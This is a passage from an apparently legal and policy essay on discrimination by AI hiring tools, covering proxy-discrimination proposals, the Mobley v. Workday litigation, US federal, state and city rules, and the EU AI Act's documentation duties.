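Under the middle methods, the company applies one formula to everyone, so no candidate can show that they gained or lost points for being a man or a woman. This differs from race-norming, the old practice of grading people of different races by different standards, but the difference may not satisfy a court that asks why the company chose that formula over others.

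Bent also asks whether a model that scores ordinary staff records is an "employment related test". If it isn't, the 1991 ban would not apply, but the general ban on disparate treatment still would. The answer could differ between an exam like New Haven's and a model that reads appraisals.

### A proposal to limit proxies

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, suggests judging models by how much they rely on proxies. The title refers to the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court struck down race-based university admissions and repeated an old warning that institutions cannot do indirectly what they cannot do directly. Fagan sees no clear legal test for when using a proxy violates that principle, and notes that institutions can use proxies to help a group or to exclude it.

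His example is a bank that predicts loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Each explains half of the variation in default risk. A statistician then adds marital status, which lenders may not use to refuse a loan, and the other two variables no longer explain anything. They had predicted default only because they indicated who was divorced. If the bank can find another variable that predicts default equally well and is unrelated to marital status, it should use that instead.

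Fagan's general rule is to prefer the model with the least total proxy power among those that predict equally well. When removing proxies slightly reduces accuracy, lawmakers could gradually develop caps on proxy power. This approach is attractive because it gives courts something to measure other than intent and does not require a quota.

The proposal works less well when the label is biased. In the company with line and support jobs, job type produces the entire gap, but adding sex to the model changes nothing. Job type therefore would not count as a proxy under the test in the bank example. Removing it would also make the model agree less with past decisions, so the employer could say that no equally accurate alternative exists. Fagan assumes the goal is lawful and examines only the means of reaching it, but a court would have to examine the target first.

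Fagan would leave the search for better models to plaintiffs, provided they can get data for testing. Such data has been hard to get in the leading case about hiring software.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools had discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites since 2017 and been rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

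Workday argued that it only sells software. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. The statutes define "employer" to include agents, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older applicants would not make its maker an agent, because the employer alone judges the applicants. Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley, the plaintiff, had found the jobs himself.

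At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't tell the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer agreed that employers who didn't know about the screening would not be liable for intentional discrimination, which would leave nobody liable if vendors could not be liable either.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday because knowing about a harmful effect does not prove an intent to cause it. By this reasoning, the invented vendor would not be liable for disparate treatment just because it knew about its tool's gap for transport managers, but the women could still bring a disparate impact claim.

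Mobley's complaint alleges that one Workday tool is trained only on data about a client's current employees and so reproduces the existing workforce. It also alleges that the tool can detect which protected groups a client disfavours and recommend their members less often. Workday told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

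*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday objected that if a tool were trained on each client's staff, its effect would vary with that staff. Lin replied that people can sue together over a common system despite differences between employers if statistics can show its overall effect. Workday's objection is likely to come up again, because training a model on one employer's staff makes it easier for that employer's habits to enter the model and harder for applicants to challenge many employers' models at once.

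The court made several more decisions in 2026:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Job applicants, as well as employees, can bring impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin dismissed some California claims and one woman's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. |
| 29 May | Workday can withhold its bias tests and does not have to produce its customers' applicant data. It must produce demographic reports about its own workforce. |
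| 22 June | The rewritten California and disability claims can proceed. Lin removed a new claim by an Asian American applicant and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had no permission to add them. |
| Early July | Workday cannot appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims by applicants. |

Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thought the March order changed little apart from the disability question. The woman in that claim has asthma and has survived cancer, and Bussing doubted that software could tell this from an application. But the rewritten complaint alleges that hiring tools can detect medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. This is the same kind of argument about proxies as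 the one about the freight company's part-time months. It has survived a motion to dismiss, but the plaintiffs did not have to prove it at that stage.

In the same ruling, Lin found enough of a connection to California because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Workday calls the claims false and says its tools consider only job qualifications and leave decisions to customers, according to HR Dive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists its 6 July report that an immediate appeal was refused.

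The May decision shows how difficult it can be to test a vendor's model. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Yet some customers who received subpoenas told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and the judge encouraged everyone involved to find a solution.

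*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that the plaintiffs asked in September to turn the other claims into a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which quotes both filings, reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. Workday also says that the three features in dispute came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

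Workday adds that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. That is a fair reason to doubt that the AI caused a given rejection through Workday's site. But showing that the features are fair would require comparing older and younger applicants' results at both sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

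### Federal policy

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). The agency had also published guidance in 2023 on measuring the impact of hiring algorithms, but it took the guidance down in January 2025. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). The EEOC then gave its offices until the end of September to close the disparate impact complaints they were still investigating.

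Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these cases themselves, as Mobley has. But the order still affects their access to evidence, because a federal investigator can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins, while most rejected applicants don't know which model scored them.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. No federal statute deals specifically with AI in hiring.

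### State and city rules

Most US rules on hiring AI ask about results, notices or records. Few of them touch the target.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training target | Selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | No duty to disclose or justify | Employer must publish them each year |
| California, employment regulations | In force since October 2025 | No duty to disclose; employer must keep data used to customise a tool | No duty to report |
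| Illinois, HB 3773 | In force since January 2026 | No duty to disclose or justify | No duty to report, but a discriminatory effect is unlawful |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Signed in May 2026; applies from 2027 | Developers must document a tool for employers, but need not justify its target | No duty to report |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Partly in force since October 2026 | Notices from October 2027 must give a tool's purpose and methods | No duty to report |

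New York City's law covers promotion as well as hiring. An independent auditor must calculate selection ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer must post a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and omits age and disability. It applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh other factors, so an employer that regards its scores as advice may decide it needs no audit. The company with line and support jobs could comply by publishing its ratio of 0.43, without mentioning that its model had learned from past promotions.

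The New York State Comptroller found in a December 2025 audit that New York City's enforcement was ineffective between July 2023 and June 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The city had misrouted complaints and reviewed posted audits superficially. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations.

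California's regulations may be more useful to someone who wants to examine a target. Employers must keep the data from an automated system for four years, including data used to develop or customise it for them. This is close to what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted, although it helps an applicant only after a dispute begins. Whether an employer tested for bias, and how well, can count for or against it in court. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will also require many businesses to explain the logic of such a system to applicants and employees who ask.

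Illinois forbids employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect on recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. It also bars them from using postal codes as a proxy for a protected trait. The Navy models that Lockwood and colleagues built relied partly on a unit's postal code, a feature an Illinois employer would need to use carefully. Employers must tell people when they use AI for these decisions, but they do not have to say what it predicts.

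Colorado's original 2024 act was the most ambitious of these laws. It required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and developers had to summarise their training data and explain how they evaluated the system. The legislature postponed the act, then replaced it before it took effect. The new version drops the general duty of care and relies mainly on documentation, notices and a chance for people to have an adverse decision reviewed.

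Connecticut's law makes clear that an employer cannot defend itself by saying that an automated tool made the decision. Mills calls this the strictest employer liability provision in any state. The provision may change less than that description suggests, because Judge Lin's 2024 order had already stated that employers cannot escape federal liability by delegating hiring. The state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but does not have to.

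A different kind of lawsuit could give applicants more information. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that Eightfold, which makes recruitment software, profiles and scores applicants without adequate disclosure. The suit relies on consumer-reporting law, which gives people rights over files that companies compile about them. If it succeeds, applicants might be able to correct errors in their data, but they still might not know what the score was meant to predict.

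### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses the target more directly than any of the American rules. It classifies systems as high-risk if they filter applications, evaluate candidates or inform promotion decisions. Vendors of these systems must write technical documentation that covers the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the system is designed to optimise for". They must also state their assumptions about what the training data measure and look for biases that could lead to discrimination.

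In the invented freight company example, the vendor would have to record that "leadership potential" meant promotion within two years at twelve other firms, and why it considered this a suitable measure. The Act does not require the vendor to publish selection rates or reach a particular ratio. It also allows vendors to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if no other method would work and they follow strict safeguards. This permission settles part of the question that US law leaves open, although European discrimination law still limits what a vendor can do with the result.

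Employers must also monitor how the system works, have trained people oversee it, and tell employees and their representatives before using it at work. Someone like Dana Ruiz could ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affected her. She would have no general right to the technical documentation. The vendor keeps that for regulators and gives the employer instructions for use.

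The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.
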